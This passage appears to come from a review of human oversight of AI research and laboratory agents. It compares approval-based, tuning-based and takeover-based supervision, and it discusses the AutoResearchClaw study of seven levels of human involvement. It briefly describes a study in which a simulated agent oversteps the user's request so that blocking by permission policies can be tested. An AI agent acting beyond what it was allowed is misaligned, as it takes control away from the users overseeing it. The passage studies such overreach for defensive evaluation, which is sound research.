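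*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could undo an action. A laboratory could require approval only for irreversible actions, much as Lightfall requires it only for high-stakes ones. If 1 in 100 of the fast instrument's measurements were irreversible, the operator would see about 18 prompts an hour. Answering them at 10 seconds each would take 3 minutes and reduce the instrument's output by only about 5%.

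### Seven degrees of involvement

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven levels of human involvement in the system of the same name, a group of language-model agents that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. The test covered ten topics in machine learning, such as how best to validate a model on a small dataset. All the experiments ran on computers, so no agent could damage a sample.

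Each paper received a quality score from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counted as acceptance. Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of the valid papers, which favors modes that often failed to produce a valid paper. The last column gives the number accepted out of all ten topics.

| Mode | Where the human takes part | Stages with human input | Valid papers | Mean score | Accepted, of 10 topics |
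|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature, experiment design, final check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final check | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | Six decisions before and after the experiment | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Every change of phase | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
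| Step-by-Step | Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that human involvement at a few important decisions works better than either full autonomy or approval of every stage. CoPilot had the best scores by a wide margin. Early input made the experiments feasible, for example by cutting a design with 240 combinations to 60, while late input kept the claims in line with the results. Using only early or only late input gave much worse results.

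The comparison with Step-by-Step is weaker than it looks, because CoPilot had only seven accepted papers to Step-by-Step's five. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 50% would require about 90 topics per mode. It is also puzzling that Step-by-Step did worse. Each mode received the same input at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step should have included everything that helped CoPilot. Liu and colleagues explain that approvals at unimportant stages add noise, but it is not obvious why simply approving a stage would make a paper worse, and the difference may be partly due to chance.

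The amount of human work is also unclear. The paper's table lists 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text gives 19 and 29. Neither count measures how much time people spent.

In a separate test, the system ran three times on each topic without human help, and the researchers kept the best result. The mean score was 5.62, higher than for every mode in the table except CoPilot. Choosing the best of three inflates the score, but the result still suggests that extra computing can replace some human involvement when runs are easy to repeat. Repeat runs might not be possible at a microscope with one fragile sample.

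A person who steps in at the right moment can catch errors that an automatic check misses. On one topic, the system working without human help compared eight ways of validating a model and got a bias of exactly zero for all of them. The automatic check accepted the numbers because the software really had recorded them. In CoPilot mode, a person asked whether the methods gave different results, and the new experiment showed that they did. The self-driving laboratory's automatic analysis accepted a yield of exactly zero in much the same way.

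AutoResearchClaw can also pause when it is uncertain, and it learns from past approvals where to pause less often. Approvals given out of fatigue could therefore teach it to pause too rarely.

### Operators against algorithms

Particle accelerators are well suited to comparing algorithms with human operators because the same task recurs and has a measurable result, such as beam size. *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (2023) considers reinforcement learning, in which the controller usually learns before it is used on the machine, and Bayesian optimization, which learns while it tunes.

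An operator can correct an optimizer by changing its acquisition function, which takes effect at the next setting. A controller trained with the wrong reward may need more training, as at the TCV tokamak. During tuning, however, a trained controller can skip much of the trial and error that an optimizer needs.

A fair comparison would give an operator, an optimizer and a trained controller the same badly adjusted magnets and the same number of attempts, and would count the time spent on training and preparation. The result would help a facility decide which of the three should tune the machine. To find out how a person should supervise the tuning, researchers would have to keep the algorithm the same and vary what the operator is allowed to do.

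### Comparisons that are missing

No experiment seems to have compared all three arrangements using the same learning agent and instrument. The phase-mapping trials tested a form of policy tuning and the robot studies tested takeovers, so the evidence for each arrangement's benefits comes from different tasks and different people, and often from comparison with a different baseline.

A direct comparison would require equal human time for each arrangement. If one group spends 50 minutes of every hour approving actions and another spends 10 minutes tuning the policy, a better result for the first group may only reflect the extra attention. Researchers could give every operator 10 minutes per hour to spend on approving batches, changing the policy or making scheduled visits.

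They would also need to plant several kinds of fault, because each arrangement has an advantage with some of them. One run might contain a proposal to measure a fragile spot, another a scalarizer aimed at the wrong peak, and a third a detector that slowly loses sensitivity. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses a similar approach with everyday computer tasks. It has a simulated agent go beyond the user's request and compares three permission conditions by how much of the task gets done, how much of the overreach people block, how many prompts they see and how long they spend intervening. An instrument study could also count the measurements taken between each fault and its correction.

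Recorded data would be enough to test the wrong-scalarizer fault, but the other two faults require a real instrument or a good simulator. Some sessions should last a whole night, since a one-hour test would reveal little about how an operator performs after seven hours of seeing nothing go wrong.
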